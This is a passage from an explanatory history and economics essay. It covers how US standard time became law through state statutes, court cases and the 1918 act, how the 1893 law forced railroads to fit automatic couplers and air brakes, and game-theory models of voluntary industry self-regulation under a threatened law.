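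Congress had already passed laws that depended on the time in Washington, such as one requiring department heads to set their employees' working hours. Brewster presumed that Congress had meant the city's own time, and he did not see how an official could substitute another meridian's. He also thought an executive order would cause confusion, because some people would treat it as law and others as advice. If bids for a government contract were due at noon, for example, a bidder who arrived at 11:55 by the old Washington time would be three minutes late by the new one.

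Brewster pointed out that Britain had passed a statute to settle what references to time meant in deeds and acts of Parliament. But according to American Heritage, the superintendent of the Naval Observatory ignored Brewster's opinion and began telegraphing railroad time to the observatory's subscribers.

The U.S. Congress established a standard of time for the District of Columbia in an act of 13 March 1884. American Heritage claims that government clocks there stayed on local time for "some years", which is hard to believe because Congress had changed the law within four months of the railroads' switch.

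### The state laws

Outside the capital, the legal time depended on the state. The Maryland General Assembly's *An Act to establish a uniform standard of time* (1884) adopted the time of the 75th meridian throughout the state, including for its courts. Maine passed a similar law in 1887 and Ohio in 1893, but many states never did. Bartky counts about fifteen states that had made standard time legal by the eve of the First World War. He thinks one later reference book confuses custom with law when it shows most states adopting standard time on 18 November 1883.

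Local solar time was slow to disappear. The Newberry Library's *Standard Time and Solar Time, 1889* describes a map, published six years after the railroads switched, that still listed conversions to solar time for many cities. In the early twentieth century, an astronomer complained that people in some cities had to allow a twenty-minute margin for appointments.

Some of the local disputes were bitter. In 1889 the Board of Education in Bellaire, Ohio, which looked after the town clock, set it to Eastern time. According to American Heritage, the city council then made it a misdemeanor to display a timepiece in public showing anything but local time. The board ignored the ordinance, and the town arrested every board member. A bill to make standard time official nationally came before Congress the same year but attracted little interest.

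### Whose noon counted?

Parrish (2003), in *Litigating Time in America at the Turn of the Twentieth Century*, found at least sixteen American cases in which courts dealt with inconsistent ways of telling time. That is not many for the whole country between 1870 and 1920, so the confusion probably seldom led to a lawsuit. But when a deadline fell within a few minutes of noon or midnight, a judge had to decide which time standard applied.

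In one Georgia case, a jury returned its verdict at 11:58 p.m. on Saturday by railroad time, which was 12:20 a.m. on Sunday by the sun. The trial judge had announced at the start of the term that he would run his court on railroad time, so he treated the verdict as Saturday's. One ground of the motion for a new trial was that the jury had returned the verdict on a Sunday.

In *Henderson v. Reynolds* (1889), Simmons wrote for the Supreme Court of Georgia that state law recognized only solar time. He cited the state code's use of "a.m." and "p.m.", which mean before and after the meridian. He thought the railroads' standard was so arbitrary that it "could as easily fix five o'clock for midnight".

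He had practical objections too. If local custom decided the time, an election could be legal in one precinct and illegal in the next because the polls had closed at different moments. Georgia required railroads to stop running freight trains by eight o'clock on Sunday mornings. Where the case was tried, railroad time was 22 minutes behind the sun, so using the railroads' clocks would have let them run freight trains 22 minutes longer. And in Augusta, where two zones met, railroads from the east and west kept times an hour apart, and neither matched the sun.

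None of this changed the result. Simmons held that the Sunday verdict was valid because the jury had begun deliberating on Saturday and it would have been cruel to keep the jurors locked up until Monday. He ordered a new trial because, just before midnight, the trial judge had told the jurors that if they did not agree, they would have to stay together all Sunday and pay for their own meals. They reached a verdict within minutes.

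In the Iowa Supreme Court case *Jones v. German Ins. Co. of Freeport, Ill* (1899), whether an insurer had to pay for a fire depended on whether "noon" meant noon by solar time or by Central time. The policy, on property in Creston, ran out at noon on 18 September 1897. The fire broke out that day at about 11:45 by solar time, which was about two and a half minutes past noon by Central time. The jury found for the policyholder, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. The judges accepted that it might be wise to use Central time throughout the state, but they would not replace solar time for the railroads' convenience without a statute.

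The policyholder was lucky to live west of the 90th meridian, where noon by the sun came later than noon by Central time. East of it, noon by the sun came first, so a policy that expired then would have ended earlier.

At least one judge, however, accepted the new time. American Heritage recounts a Massachusetts case in which a man named Clapp was due in court between nine and ten o'clock and appeared at 9:45 by the new time, or 10:01 by the old. The magistrate, who opposed the time change, ruled that Clapp had missed his appointment. On appeal, the other side's lawyer objected that the state legislature had never adopted the new time. But Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., later a justice of the U.S. Supreme Court, ruled that Clapp was entitled to follow the new time.

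So widespread use did not reliably make standard time the legal time. The Georgia judge had announced in advance which clock he would use, and the state's highest court still said he was wrong.

### Who lost daylight?

The new time mattered to most people because it changed what time it got dark. According to Bartky, standard time ran behind the sun at the zones' eastern edges, by up to 32 minutes in the Eastern zone and 45 in the Central zone. At the western edges it ran ahead, by as much as 66 minutes in the Central zone.

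Savannah was one of the cities that lost evening light. Allen put all of Georgia in the Central zone, so the city had to set its clocks back by about 35 minutes, and the sun set that much earlier by the clock. The local and Central sunset times below are from Bartky. The Eastern times are an hour later than the Central ones and are what Savannah would have had in the neighboring zone.

| Date | Local time | Central time | Eastern time |
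|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December | 4:55 | 4:20 | 5:20 |
| 1 March | 5:58 | 5:22 | 6:22 |
| 1 June | 7:01 | 6:26 | 7:26 |
| 1 September | 6:24 | 5:49 | 6:49 |

Savannah tried Central time and then rejected it. Allen then asked the state of Georgia to adopt standard time, without success. Augusta gave up standard time in 1888 and moved the city clock forward 32 minutes.

Detroit, Port Huron and several Ohio cities also resisted. The strongest and longest-lasting opposition was in the eastern parts of the two zones, where the sun set earlier by the clock, even though clock and sun differed most in the west. This suggests that people minded dark evenings more than the size of the change, though the western edge of the Central zone probably also had fewer people to complain.

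Working people seem to have objected most to standard time. In Bangor, it would have put the clocks back by about 25 minutes, and Mayor Frederick Cummings called it a "manifest injustice" to laborers who worked ten hours a day. After he vetoed the change twice, the council put it to a referendum in March 1884. Lasker found that voters rejected standard time by almost six to one, and that support was lowest in the wards with the most working-class residents, who apparently feared a longer workday. The workday would have stayed the same length, but a shift that ended at six would have ended about 25 minutes later by the sun, so in some months workers would have walked home in the dark instead of in daylight.

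Cummings also argued that local time was the true time, but this argument was weaker. Clocks kept an average of the sun's time over the year, so on the day before the railroads switched, the sun was highest over Bangor about fifteen minutes before the town's clocks struck noon.

Bangor adopted standard time on 17 April 1887, after Maine had made it the law statewide. The new mayor was so reluctant to overrule the referendum that he consulted several lawyers before he let anyone change the clocks. In Bath, on the Maine coast, a town meeting voted 605 to 157 to go back to local time anyway. American Heritage reports that the town's officers overruled the vote, but the mayor found a compromise. He kept the public clocks on standard time and had the town bell rung twenty minutes early, so that it still marked seven, noon, one and six by local time.

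### Was it hostility to the railroads?

Some historians attribute the resistance to resentment of the railroads' power, or of modern life in general, and there is some evidence for this. Lasker writes that the opponents in Bangor claimed to be defending "God Almighty's time" against "Payson Tucker's time". Tucker was the general manager of the Maine Central Railroad. In Tennessee, according to American Heritage, a preacher smashed his watch with a hammer in the pulpit.

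Bartky doubts that dislike of the railroads was the main reason for the opposition. People disliked the railroads all over the country in the 1880s, so he would expect protests everywhere. But he found no written attacks on the companies in regions where the clocks had moved only a little, and the ministers of New York, Chicago and Philadelphia did not denounce the new time. The opposition was concentrated in Maine, Ohio and Georgia, along the edges of the zones.

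Bartky also thinks historians have taken a famous Indianapolis Sentinel article too seriously. The article said that people would have to marry by railroad time and that ministers would have to preach by it. Milliken calls it a "scathing condemnation", but Bartky reads it as tongue-in-cheek and notes that the paper had run another humorous item on the time change two days earlier. The article's prediction that the sun, moon and stars would also have to give in certainly sounds like a joke.

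Bartky's argument explains well where people objected but explains less about how they felt, and in Bangor they plainly did blame the railroad. Party politics mattered there too, since the four Republican aldermen voted to override the mayor's first veto and the three Democrats voted to uphold it. The early sunsets probably gave people a reason to complain, and the railroads were the obvious ones to blame.

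The railroads had little reason to help a town that disliked its time zone. Allen had drawn the boundaries to suit train crews and timetables, and he answered to the railroads. A town could refuse standard time altogether, as Savannah did, but it had no public body to ask for a different zone.

### Daylight saving

Congress finally acted because of a different proposal, daylight saving. In 1908 the British Parliament considered and rejected a bill, inspired by the campaigner William Willett, to move the clocks forward an hour in summer. Willett wrote to every member of Congress, and few were much interested. But Germany and Britain adopted daylight saving in 1916 to conserve fuel during the First World War, and the United States entered the war the next year.

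Some supporters hoped that daylight saving could spread through voluntary local action, much as standard time had. President Taft had urged communities to adopt it by ordinance, and Cincinnati, his hometown, did. But a town meeting on Nantucket voted against it, and so did Harvard College students, by 689 to 393. The New York Times once called daylight saving "an act of madness". The war changed its editors' minds, but they warned that daylight saving would work only if the whole country had to move its clocks together.

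They were probably right. Most big cities had changed their clocks by only a few minutes in 1883, but daylight saving would move every clock by an hour, twice a year. American Heritage explains that Congress also needed everyone to start from the same time, so it had to make standard time compulsory before introducing daylight saving. The U.S. Congress (1918) put daylight first in the law's title, "An Act To save daylight and to provide standard time for the United States". President Wilson signed it on 19 March 1918, less than two weeks before the clocks were due to go forward.

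When Wilson signed the time act in 1918, the federal government was already running the railroads. He had taken control of them for the war, and two days after the time act he signed a law setting out how the government would compensate their owners. People who cite 1918 as a case of government approving an industry's own rule tend to leave this out. The companies that had designed the time zones were in a weak position to object to losing control of the zones.

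### What the 1918 act changed

The act kept the most important part of the railroads' plan by basing four zones on the meridians that Allen had used for the United States, each an hour from the next. It added a fifth zone for Alaska. It also required the Interstate Commerce Commission to set the limits of each zone and allowed the commission to change them later. Congress told the commission to consider "the convenience of commerce" as well as the railroads' "existing junction points and division points," so the railroads' needs were no longer the only ones that counted.

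The act also dealt with the problem Brewster had raised in 1883. Deadlines in federal laws and rules now followed the standard time of the zone where the person had to act, so bidders in Washington and Denver could both tell when a noon deadline fell. Railroads that carried goods or passengers between states had to run on zone time too.

But the act did not mention private contracts or state courts, so it did not directly settle cases like the fire in Creston. Local governments also kept choosing their own time until 1967.

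### Redrawing the zones

The commission moved the boundaries far in some places. According to Bartky, it set careful criteria for where the zones should meet and followed the theory of hour-wide zones much more closely than Allen had. In theory, each zone extends seven and a half degrees of longitude either side of its central meridian, so the clock is never more than thirty minutes from solar time. Allen's Central zone had been nearly twice that wide. The commission also ended the practice of running boundaries through the middle of cities, which had suited the railroads because trains often changed crews and timetables there.

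Clocks in parts of Florida, Georgia and Ohio abruptly went forward by two hours, one for the move from Central to Eastern time and one for daylight saving. In the long run, though, Eastern time gave these places later sunsets, which Savannah had lacked in 1883.

The new boundaries were awkward for the railroads because trains could now cross into another zone far from any convenient place to change time. The commission therefore allowed "operating exceptions", which let a railroad keep using one zone's time in the next zone until its trains reached a suitable stopping point. Passengers could still go by the time of the zone they were in, while the crews used the railroad's time.

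This reversed the arrangement of 1883, since the commission now drew the boundaries for the public and gave the railroads exceptions where they needed them. The exceptions caused the public very little trouble, so it seems that many towns near the edges had put up with early sunsets because of a problem the railroads could have solved another way. But Allen might not have been able to get 570 railroads to agree to a more complicated system.

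Later law kept the exceptions. Under the U.S. Code, zone time now governs the movement of trains and other carriers "insofar as practicable", and the Secretary of Transportation decides what is practicable.

### The Uniform Time Act

Congress repealed daylight saving, its own addition to the 1918 act, in 1919, after the war had ended. Many cities and counties then adopted it on their own. From 1920 the railroads kept standard time all year while many of the places they served moved their clocks forward in summer, so travelers again had to know whether a timetable matched the local clocks. The exception was the Second World War, when Congress brought back daylight saving nationwide, all year round. After the war it left the decision to local governments again.

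So national law did not bring uniform time at once. For much of the next half-century, clocks in different places differed by an hour in summer, more than most cities' local time had ever differed from standard time. The Uniform Time Act of 1966 overrode local time laws from 1967 and, in Bartky's view, led at once to near-total uniformity. When he wrote in 1989, only about 3 percent of the population lived in places that did not observe daylight saving.

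The zones' boundaries have continued to move, often because people who live near them have asked. Milliken notes that some shifted after counties successfully appealed to be moved from one zone to another. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation, who took over from the Interstate Commerce Commission, to promote the same standard of time throughout each zone.

El Paso, Texas, shows how the process of setting time zone boundaries changed. Allen had extended the Pacific zone that far to suit the railroads. The U.S. Code records a 1970 law that let the Secretary of Transportation move El Paso County from Central to Mountain time if its commissioners asked in writing.

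## Why did the same railroads need a law to fit safer couplers and brakes?

In 1887, four years after the railroads changed their clocks, their car managers chose a standard automatic coupler, but most companies did not fit it. When Congress made automatic couplers compulsory in March 1893, fewer than a quarter of the country's cars and engines had one. The new couplers and brakes were expensive, and a railroad gained little from them until neighboring railroads fitted them too. They mainly protected brakemen, whose injuries cost their employers very little.

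### Coupling and braking by hand

In the 1880s most freight cars had link-and-pin couplers, in which a link joined two cars and a pin held each end of the link in place. A brakeman had to step between the cars to drop in or pull out a pin, often while the cars were moving. According to *The Strongest Handshake In The World*, Invention & Technology's history of the coupler, brakemen said they could recognize a fellow trainman from a distance by his missing fingers.

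To slow a freight train, brakemen went along the tops of the moving cars and set the brakes by hand. Some fell off, and others hit something overhead. In 1889, braking killed 3.25 of every thousand American trainmen and coupling cars killed 1.73, according to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993) reports that in 1893 there was one injury for every nine trainmen and one death for every 115.

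Eli Janney, a clerk in a Virginia dry goods store, patented a safer coupler in 1873. He got the idea by hooking the fingers of his two hands together. Each car had a steel coupler shaped somewhat like a hand, and when two cars bumped, the couplers hooked together without anyone standing between the cars.

George Westinghouse's automatic air brake let the engineer brake the whole train from the locomotive. A pipe of compressed air ran the length of the train, and each car had its own air reservoir. When the engineer let air out of the pipe, the drop in pressure allowed air to flow from each reservoir into a cylinder that set the car's brakes. If the train broke in two, the pipe lost its air and the brakes came on automatically (Usselman 1984, *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*).

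### A standard that few freight cars used

Railroads adopted both inventions for passenger trains. By 1889, according to Usselman's figures, about 92 percent of passenger cars and less than 8 percent of freight cars had automatic air brakes. The Pennsylvania Railroad, which later helped Allen with Western Union, adopted Janney's coupler for its passenger cars in 1876 but kept the link and pin on its 13,697 freight cars.

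Railroads probably had a stronger incentive to fit safer equipment to passenger cars than to freight cars because passengers could choose not to travel. McDonald writes that newspaper coverage of train wrecks frightened many Americans so much that they refused to travel by rail. Passenger cars also seldom left their own railroad, so a company could equip all of them and get the full benefit. Freight cars traveled all over the country on other companies' lines, so their couplers had to work with those on other companies' cars.

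The Master Car Builders' Association, a society of the mid-level managers who bought and repaired railroad cars, was responsible for choosing a common design. It put off the decision year after year. It began testing the better designs in 1885 and made Janney's type the standard in 1887, by which time inventors had patented more than 4,000 couplers. The association standardized only the coupler's outline, as Webb explains in *The Economics Of Railroad Construction*, so manufacturers could vary the rest and their couplers would still join. In 1888 the firm that made Janney's couplers gave up part of its patent rights so competitors could make compatible ones without paying a fee.

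The railroads now had a tested design that other manufacturers could make. But the association could only recommend it, and in 1888 fewer than a tenth of the country's nearly one million freight cars had safety couplers. Invention & Technology concludes that "apparently everybody was waiting for everyone else to act."

The railroads had a better excuse for not fitting air brakes. During trials on long freight trains in 1886, the air drained only from the front of the pipe, so the rear cars braked late. Westinghouse fixed this in 1887 with a larger pipe and a different valve. Until then, railroads may have been right to keep air brakes off their long freight trains.

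### Why they waited

Opponents of a federal law said it would cost the railroads $25 million to $30 million, or about $25 to $30 for each freight car in the country. Railroad lobbyists told legislators that this would bankrupt the industry.

A railroad that equipped its own cars gained little at first. An automatic coupler saves the brakeman from going between two cars only if both cars have one. If a tenth of all cars have them and trains mix cars at random, only one coupling in a hundred is between two equipped cars. If half the cars have them, it is one in four. Air brakes had a similar problem, since a car without the pipe cut off the air to every car behind it.

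Some western railroads, including the Union Pacific and the Santa Fe, did put air brakes on their freight trains early. They had mountain routes, where good brakes were worth more, and Usselman notes that common ownership made it easier for them to act together.

The law also made accidents cheap for the railroads. Aldrich explains that courts usually rejected a worker's claim if he had accepted the risk, if a fellow employee had caused the accident, or if he was partly at fault. Surveys from about 1900 found that only about half of workers' deaths led to any compensation, which averaged around half a year's pay. Aldrich estimates that a worker's death cost a railroad perhaps $200.

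Coupling killed 433 railroad employees in 1893 and injured 11,277, according to McChord's *Prevention of Railroad Accidents* (1913). At $200 each, the deaths would have cost the railroads about $87,000. Even if every injury had cost as much as a death, which is very unlikely, the total would have been about $2.3 million a year. New equipment that prevented all these accidents would still have taken more than ten years to pay for itself in avoided claims.

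The equipment might have paid for itself in other ways, such as by letting trains run faster. Usselman grants that the railroads may have been right to wait, because air brakes raised productivity much less than steel rails did. But he found from the managers' letters and meetings that they did not fully understand this at the time.

### The campaign for a law

Connecticut, Massachusetts and a few other states passed coupler laws in the 1880s. McChord, a member of the Interstate Commerce Commission, thought these laws had made matters worse because they led railroads to adopt different couplers in different states, even though the cars had to run together. McDonald writes that the conflicting laws led some in the industry to ask for a federal law.

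The best-known campaigner was Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer and part-time preacher who had seen a brakeman crush his hand between two cars. He wrote newspaper articles, spoke in churches and addressed the Master Car Builders. In 1883 he joined Iowa's railroad commission, where he eventually got a state safety law passed. He then began lobbying Congress. The Interstate Commerce Commission's secretary, Edward Moseley, took up the cause in 1889, and the commission's first accident statistics showed how dangerous trainmen's work was.

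President Benjamin Harrison asked Congress for a law in four annual messages in a row. He compared the danger railroad workers faced to that of a soldier in wartime. In 1892 he reported that the railroads were using forty-seven different styles of coupler.

The unions' role is less clear. McDonald says they strongly supported safety legislation, but Invention & Technology calls them "surprisingly passive" about couplers. The two accounts may describe different years, since the unions were still growing in the 1880s. The House approved the final version of the bill by 181 to 85.

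### What the act required

In *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads* (1893), the U.S. Congress gave the railroads until 1 January 1898 to equip their interstate trains with new brakes and couplers. After that date, enough cars in each train needed power brakes for the engineer to control its speed without brakemen using the hand brakes. Every car needed couplers that joined "automatically by impact" and that workers could uncouple without going between the cars.

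Each violation carried a penalty of $100. A railroad that had equipped its own cars could refuse other lines' cars that lacked compatible brakes. If illegal equipment injured a worker, the railroad could no longer argue that he had accepted the risk by staying in his job. This removed one of the defenses that had made accidents cheap for railroads.

Congress drew on the industry's own standards. The act did not name a coupler, but by about 1910, according to Webb, every automatic coupler in use had the outline that the Master Car Builders had chosen. Congress also asked the American Railway Association, which Bartky notes was the successor of the General Time Convention, to set a standard height for drawbars, the bars that carried the couplers. If the association failed to set one, the Interstate Commerce Commission was to do so. The association acted promptly, and the commission adopted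 its standard in June 1893.

### Getting the railroads to comply

The railroads missed the deadline. By the middle of 1898 only 68 percent of cars had safety couplers. Many companies said the depression of the 1890s had kept them from buying air brakes, and the commission extended the deadline twice, finally to 1 August 1900.

Four days after the final deadline, a Southern Pacific brakeman named Johnson had to couple an engine to a dining car at Promontory, Utah. The railroad owned both, and both had automatic couplers, but the two types would not join. He went between the vehicles, and the bumpers crushed his hand so badly that he lost it. A federal appeals court ruled for the railroad, partly because each vehicle had the equipment the act required. In *Johnson v. Southern Pacific* (1904), Chief Justice Fuller wrote for the Supreme Court that this reading was too narrow. The act let railroads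 choose their own couplers, but the couplers had to work with one another.

The brake rule required power brakes on "a sufficient number of cars," which proved too vague to enforce, so in 1903 Congress required them on at least half the cars in a train. The commission raised this minimum to 85 percent in 1910.

The commission also had to check that the equipment worked. It appointed its first inspector in 1899 and had 31 by 1913. In 1904 the inspectors found defects in about 312 of every thousand cars they inspected. By 1911 the rate had fallen to about 45 per thousand, according to McChord.

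Webb reports that the share of railroad equipment with automatic couplers rose from less than 8 percent in 1889 to 99.3 percent by 1910. Over the same period, the share with train brakes rose from less than 12 percent to more than 98 percent.

### Casualties before and after

The figures below for trainmen hurt while coupling and uncoupling cars come from McDonald, who took them from a railroad trade journal. Dividing them by the number of trainmen gives the rates in the last two columns.

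| Year | Trainmen | Deaths | Injuries | Deaths per 1,000 | Injuries per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.7 | 49 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 181 | 5,539 | 1.1 | 35 |
| 1896 | 162,876 | 157 | 6,457 | 1.0 | 40 |
| 1899 | 178,851 | 180 | 5,055 | 1.0 | 28 |
| 1901 | 209,043 | 163 | 2,377 | 0.8 | 11 |
| 1904 | 253,834 | 269 | 3,506 | 1.1 | 14 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.7 | 11 |

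The injury rate fell by 60 percent between 1899 and 1901, just as the final deadline arrived. This is probably the best statistical evidence that the law worked.

The deaths are harder to interpret. The death rate dropped by a third between 1893 and 1894, more than three years before even the original deadline. The depression may explain some of the drop, since the railroads employed fewer trainmen and presumably ran fewer trains. By 1904 the death rate was almost back to its 1894 level. The trade journal suspected that better reporting of accidents in later years had hidden some of the improvement, and McDonald warns that the early records are inconsistent.

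Coupling also became safer in Britain, where coupling deaths per thousand trainmen fell from 0.94 in 1889 to 0.74 in 1901. In the United States they fell from 1.73 to 0.78, so the American rate went from nearly twice the British rate to about the same. But the new equipment did not prevent most kinds of fatal accident, and Aldrich reports that the death rate for American trainmen from all causes rose from 6.45 per thousand in 1895 to 7.35 in 1901.

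McChord's figures are higher because they cover all railroad employees. He counts 209 deaths and 2,966 injuries from coupling in 1911, down from 433 and 11,277 in 1893, even though the number of cars and engines had almost doubled.

### How much credit do the railroads deserve?

Aldrich gives the railroads more credit than most accounts do. He points out that the new equipment made them more productive as well as safer, and that they began to install it after 1888, before any federal law. Usselman argues that most companies put air brakes on freight trains only after they had worked out new ways of making technical decisions together.

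Benjamin Schwantes, another historian, is more critical. In *Can All Be As Safe By Any Other System?*, he argues that managers resented being told their operating practices were flawed and did not make the railroads safer until governments regulated them directly. Yet he also describes a successful case of self-regulation, in which the Pennsylvania Railroad used the General Time Convention to spread common operating rules. Railroads across the country quickly adopted these rules in the 1890s, according to his *Knowledge Generation, Managerial Reform, and Self-Regulation in the Nineteenth-Century American Railroad Industry*. The Pennsylvania used both persuasion and pressure, but the rules, unlike safer couplers and brakes, did not require railroads to re-equip a million freight cars.

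The adoption figures partly support Aldrich. The share of equipment with automatic couplers rose from under 8 percent in 1889 to about 23 percent in 1893, or roughly four percentage points a year. At that rate the railroads would have finished in about 1912. They might have sped up on their own, because each newly equipped car made the others more useful. But Congress was already holding hearings on safety bills in 1890, so the threat of a law may have prompted some of the early progress. The railroads had started without a federal mandate, but the law probably got them to finish years earlier.

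### Couplers and clocks

Adopting a standard coupler was partly a coordination problem, like adopting standard time. Every railroad wanted its cars to fit the others', and it was best to switch when everyone else did. But a railroad could reset its clocks in minutes, and in most large cities the change was barely noticeable. Fitting new couplers and brakes took years, and a railroad that started early had to keep coupling its new equipment to other companies' old cars.

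The deadline in the 1893 act helped the railroads coordinate, much as Allen's date had in 1883, because each railroad could expect the others to switch. But safer couplers and brakes were also costly, and much of the benefit went to the brakemen. A date alone would not have made the railroads pay for them, so the act needed penalties too.

Enforcement remained necessary after the railroads installed the equipment. They had a good reason to keep using couplers of the same shape, since their cars had to join, but less reason to spend money on repairs that mainly protected their workers. In 1904, inspectors were still finding defects in nearly a third of the cars they checked.

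## When does theory say that voluntary rules serve the public?

Economists have built several models of firms that regulate themselves under the threat of a law. Their results suggest that the public does well if the law is a real possibility and people can still campaign for it when the voluntary rules fall short. The public can lose if the voluntary rules prevent a law that had a good chance of passing, or if the firms do not follow them.

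### Why firms ignore a costly standard

Suppose two competing firms each decide whether to follow a safety standard. Following it costs a firm 3. Each firm that follows it brings a benefit of 2 to itself, 2 to its competitor, and 5 to the public. The competitor might benefit because fewer accidents make customers trust the whole industry more. If both firms follow the standard, each gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If only one does, it gets 2 − 3 = −1, and its competitor gets 2 at no cost.

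A coordination standard, by comparison, might cost each firm 1 to adopt and be worth 2 to each, but only if both adopt it. The table shows each firm's payoff, with the first firm's listed first.

| First firm | Second firm | Costly safety standard | Coordination standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | Follows | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Follows | Ignores | −1 and 2 | −1 and 0 |
| Ignores | Follows | 2 and −1 | 0 and −1 |
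| Ignores | Ignores | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The payoffs differ only for a firm that ignores a standard its competitor follows. With the coordination standard, that firm gets 0 and would get 1 by joining in, much like a city in White's model of standard time once enough others had switched. With the safety standard, it gets 2, so it does better to stay out. The same is true if its competitor ignores the safety standard, since 0 is more than −1. The safety standard therefore creates a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms ignore it and get 0, when each would get 1 if both followed it, and the public misses out on 10.

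A fine of more than 1 for ignoring the standard would solve the problem, because each company would then do better by following it, whatever its competitor did. The penalties in the 1893 coupler law worked this way.

The threat of a law can also help. Suppose a legislature will pass a law that costs each firm a further 2 unless both follow the standard voluntarily. If a firm expects its competitor to follow the standard, it now gets 1 by following and 2 − 2 = 0 by ignoring it, so it follows. But if it expects its competitor to ignore the standard, it gets −3 by following and −2 by ignoring it, so it ignores it too. The threat makes the costly standard something like a coordination standard, which each firm will follow only if it expects the other to do so.

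### A package that helps or blocks

In a simple example, a law would cost an industry 100 and benefit the public by 200. The industry offers a voluntary package that costs it 30, benefits the public by 90 and removes the threat of the law. Whether the public gains depends on how likely the law was to pass.

| Chance of the law | Law's expected cost to industry | Industry's gain from the package | Law's expected benefit to the public | Public's gain from the package |
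|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | −10 | 40 | 50 |
| 40% | 40 | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| 60% | 60 | 30 | 120 | −30 |

At 40 percent, both sides gain 10 in expectation. At 60 percent, the industry gains 30 and the public loses 30, so the package only transfers money from the public to the industry. At 20 percent, the public would want the package, but the industry would prefer to risk the law.

In general, if the law costs the industry C and benefits the public by B, and the package costs c and brings a benefit of b, both sides gain when the law's probability p satisfies

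c/C < p < b/B

In the example, both sides gain if the law's chance of passing is between 30 and 45 percent. A deal is possible only because the package delivers 45 percent of the law's benefit for 30 percent of its cost, which is plausible if firms start with the cheapest measures.

The example simplifies by treating the industry as a single firm, so nobody can free-ride by leaving the package to competitors. It also assumes that the industry keeps its promises even after the threat has gone, and that the law would have been a good one. The public has no say in whether the package settles the matter.

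### When the public can still fight

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models pollution control as a three-stage game in which the public has that choice. The Journal of Law and Economics published the paper in 2000.

First, a group of identical firms decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The cut is binding, for instance because they build it into their equipment. Consumers then see what the firms have done and decide whether to organize and lobby for a stricter rule. If they do, the rule depends on how much each side spends on lobbying. Finally, the firms choose how much to produce.

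Organizing is hard for consumers, who have to find out what the pollution does to them and agree on what to ask for. So they will accept a smaller cut in pollution if they can get it without organizing. The firms can take advantage of this by cutting pollution just enough that consumers don't organize.

How much the firms cut depends on how much it costs consumers to organize. If the cost is so high that consumers would never lobby, the firms do nothing. As the cost falls, the firms have to offer more. If it falls very low, keeping consumers out of politics may cost the firms more than fighting them, and the firms may again cut nothing voluntarily. Maxwell and colleagues are therefore wary of public money for consumer lobbying, which could leave both sides worse off.

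Their main result is that when firms do forestall a rule in this way, both they and consumers are better off than if they had fought over it. The firms must gain, or they would not have made the cut. For consumers, a voluntary cut makes them less eager to lobby and the firms more eager to resist, so if a fight did break out, the government would require less additional cleanup. But the required cleanup falls by less than the voluntary cut, so total cleanup still goes up. Consumers could therefore get cleaner air from a fight after the cut than from one before it, and if they decide not to fight, they must prefer the voluntary cut alone to that outcome.

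The same reasoning applies to the example if the law has a 60 percent chance of passing when the public pays for a campaign and no chance otherwise. With the package in place, the law would add a benefit of 110. A 60 percent chance of that is worth 66, so the public will drop the campaign only if it costs at least 66. Without the package, a campaign that expensive would have been worth at most 120 − 66 = 54, which is less than the 90 the package is worth. The package therefore benefits a public that chooses to stop campaigning, even if the campaign would have had a 60 percent chance of success.

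So the public loses 30 only if the package ends the campaign without its consent. That could easily happen. Lyon's magazine article *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003) notes that an industry acting together can convince politicians that the most urgent problems have already been solved. This doesn't worry Lyon much, because activists who are still unhappy can return to politics with the resources they saved. But if legislators have turned to other issues, those resources may achieve less than before.

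The result is also limited because it compares the voluntary cut only with what lobbying would have produced. Maxwell and colleagues show that lobbying leads to weaker pollution rules than would be best for society, and self-regulation may lead to even weaker ones. The proof holds only if one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's extra spending works.

A more serious problem is probably that all the consumers in the model are alike. In the 1880s, railroad passengers and brakemen were in different positions, and the passengers had the cars with good brakes. An industry might satisfy the people best able to make trouble for it and neglect those who bear most of the risk.

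### Bargaining with a regulator

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a negotiation between a regulator and a polluter who both know that legislation may follow if they do not agree. Segerson and Miceli find that with a single firm, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the same law has a 60 percent chance of passing, and the first measures are cheap and later ones expensive, so that doing half of what the law requires costs a quarter as much as doing all of it. A firm that does 60 percent for certain gives the public a benefit of 120, equal to the law's expected benefit, but pays only 36, compared with an expected 60 under the law. The firm would do up to about 77 percent rather than risk the law, so any agreement between 60 and 77 percent leaves both sides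 better off. If the law had a 40 percent chance of passing, the range would be 40 to about 63 percent.

A stronger threat therefore lets the regulator ask for more. Segerson and Miceli likewise find that a firm generally agrees to more abatement when a law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the firm may even agree to the level of abatement that is best for society, though this is not guaranteed.

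A regulator who bargained hard for the public would reject a package worth 90 if the law had an expected value of 120. So the 60 percent case in the example is more likely when an industry writes its own package without needing anyone to accept it on the public's behalf. But government involvement does not guarantee that an agreement will benefit the public. Hansen (1997) modeled several ways that governments and polluters might reach agreements and could not rule out ones that raised firms' costs and still left society worse off.

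### How likely does the law need to be?

*Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson 2018), a review of the subject, cites several scholars who say that voluntary action works best under a strong threat of regulation. But in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, Lyon and Maxwell (2004) use a simple model to show that a stronger threat can also lead an industry to do less.

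An industry first makes a voluntary cut that it cannot reverse. An environmental group then decides whether to pay for a campaign. If the group pays, the regulator proposes a law, which passes with probability p. As before, doing half of what the law requires costs a quarter as much as doing all of it.

Suppose the law would cost the industry 100 and be worth 200 to the group, and a campaign costs 20. If the industry has already done a share s of what the law requires, a campaign can still gain the group 200(1 − s), with probability p. The group stays out if this is worth no more than the campaign costs, so the industry needs to do

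s = 1 − 20/(200p)

If the law has less than a 10 percent chance of passing, the group never campaigns and the industry doesn't need to do anything. Above that, the industry compares the cost of keeping the group from campaigning with the expected cost of the law.

| Chance that the law passes | Share the industry must do | Cost of doing it | Law's expected cost | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
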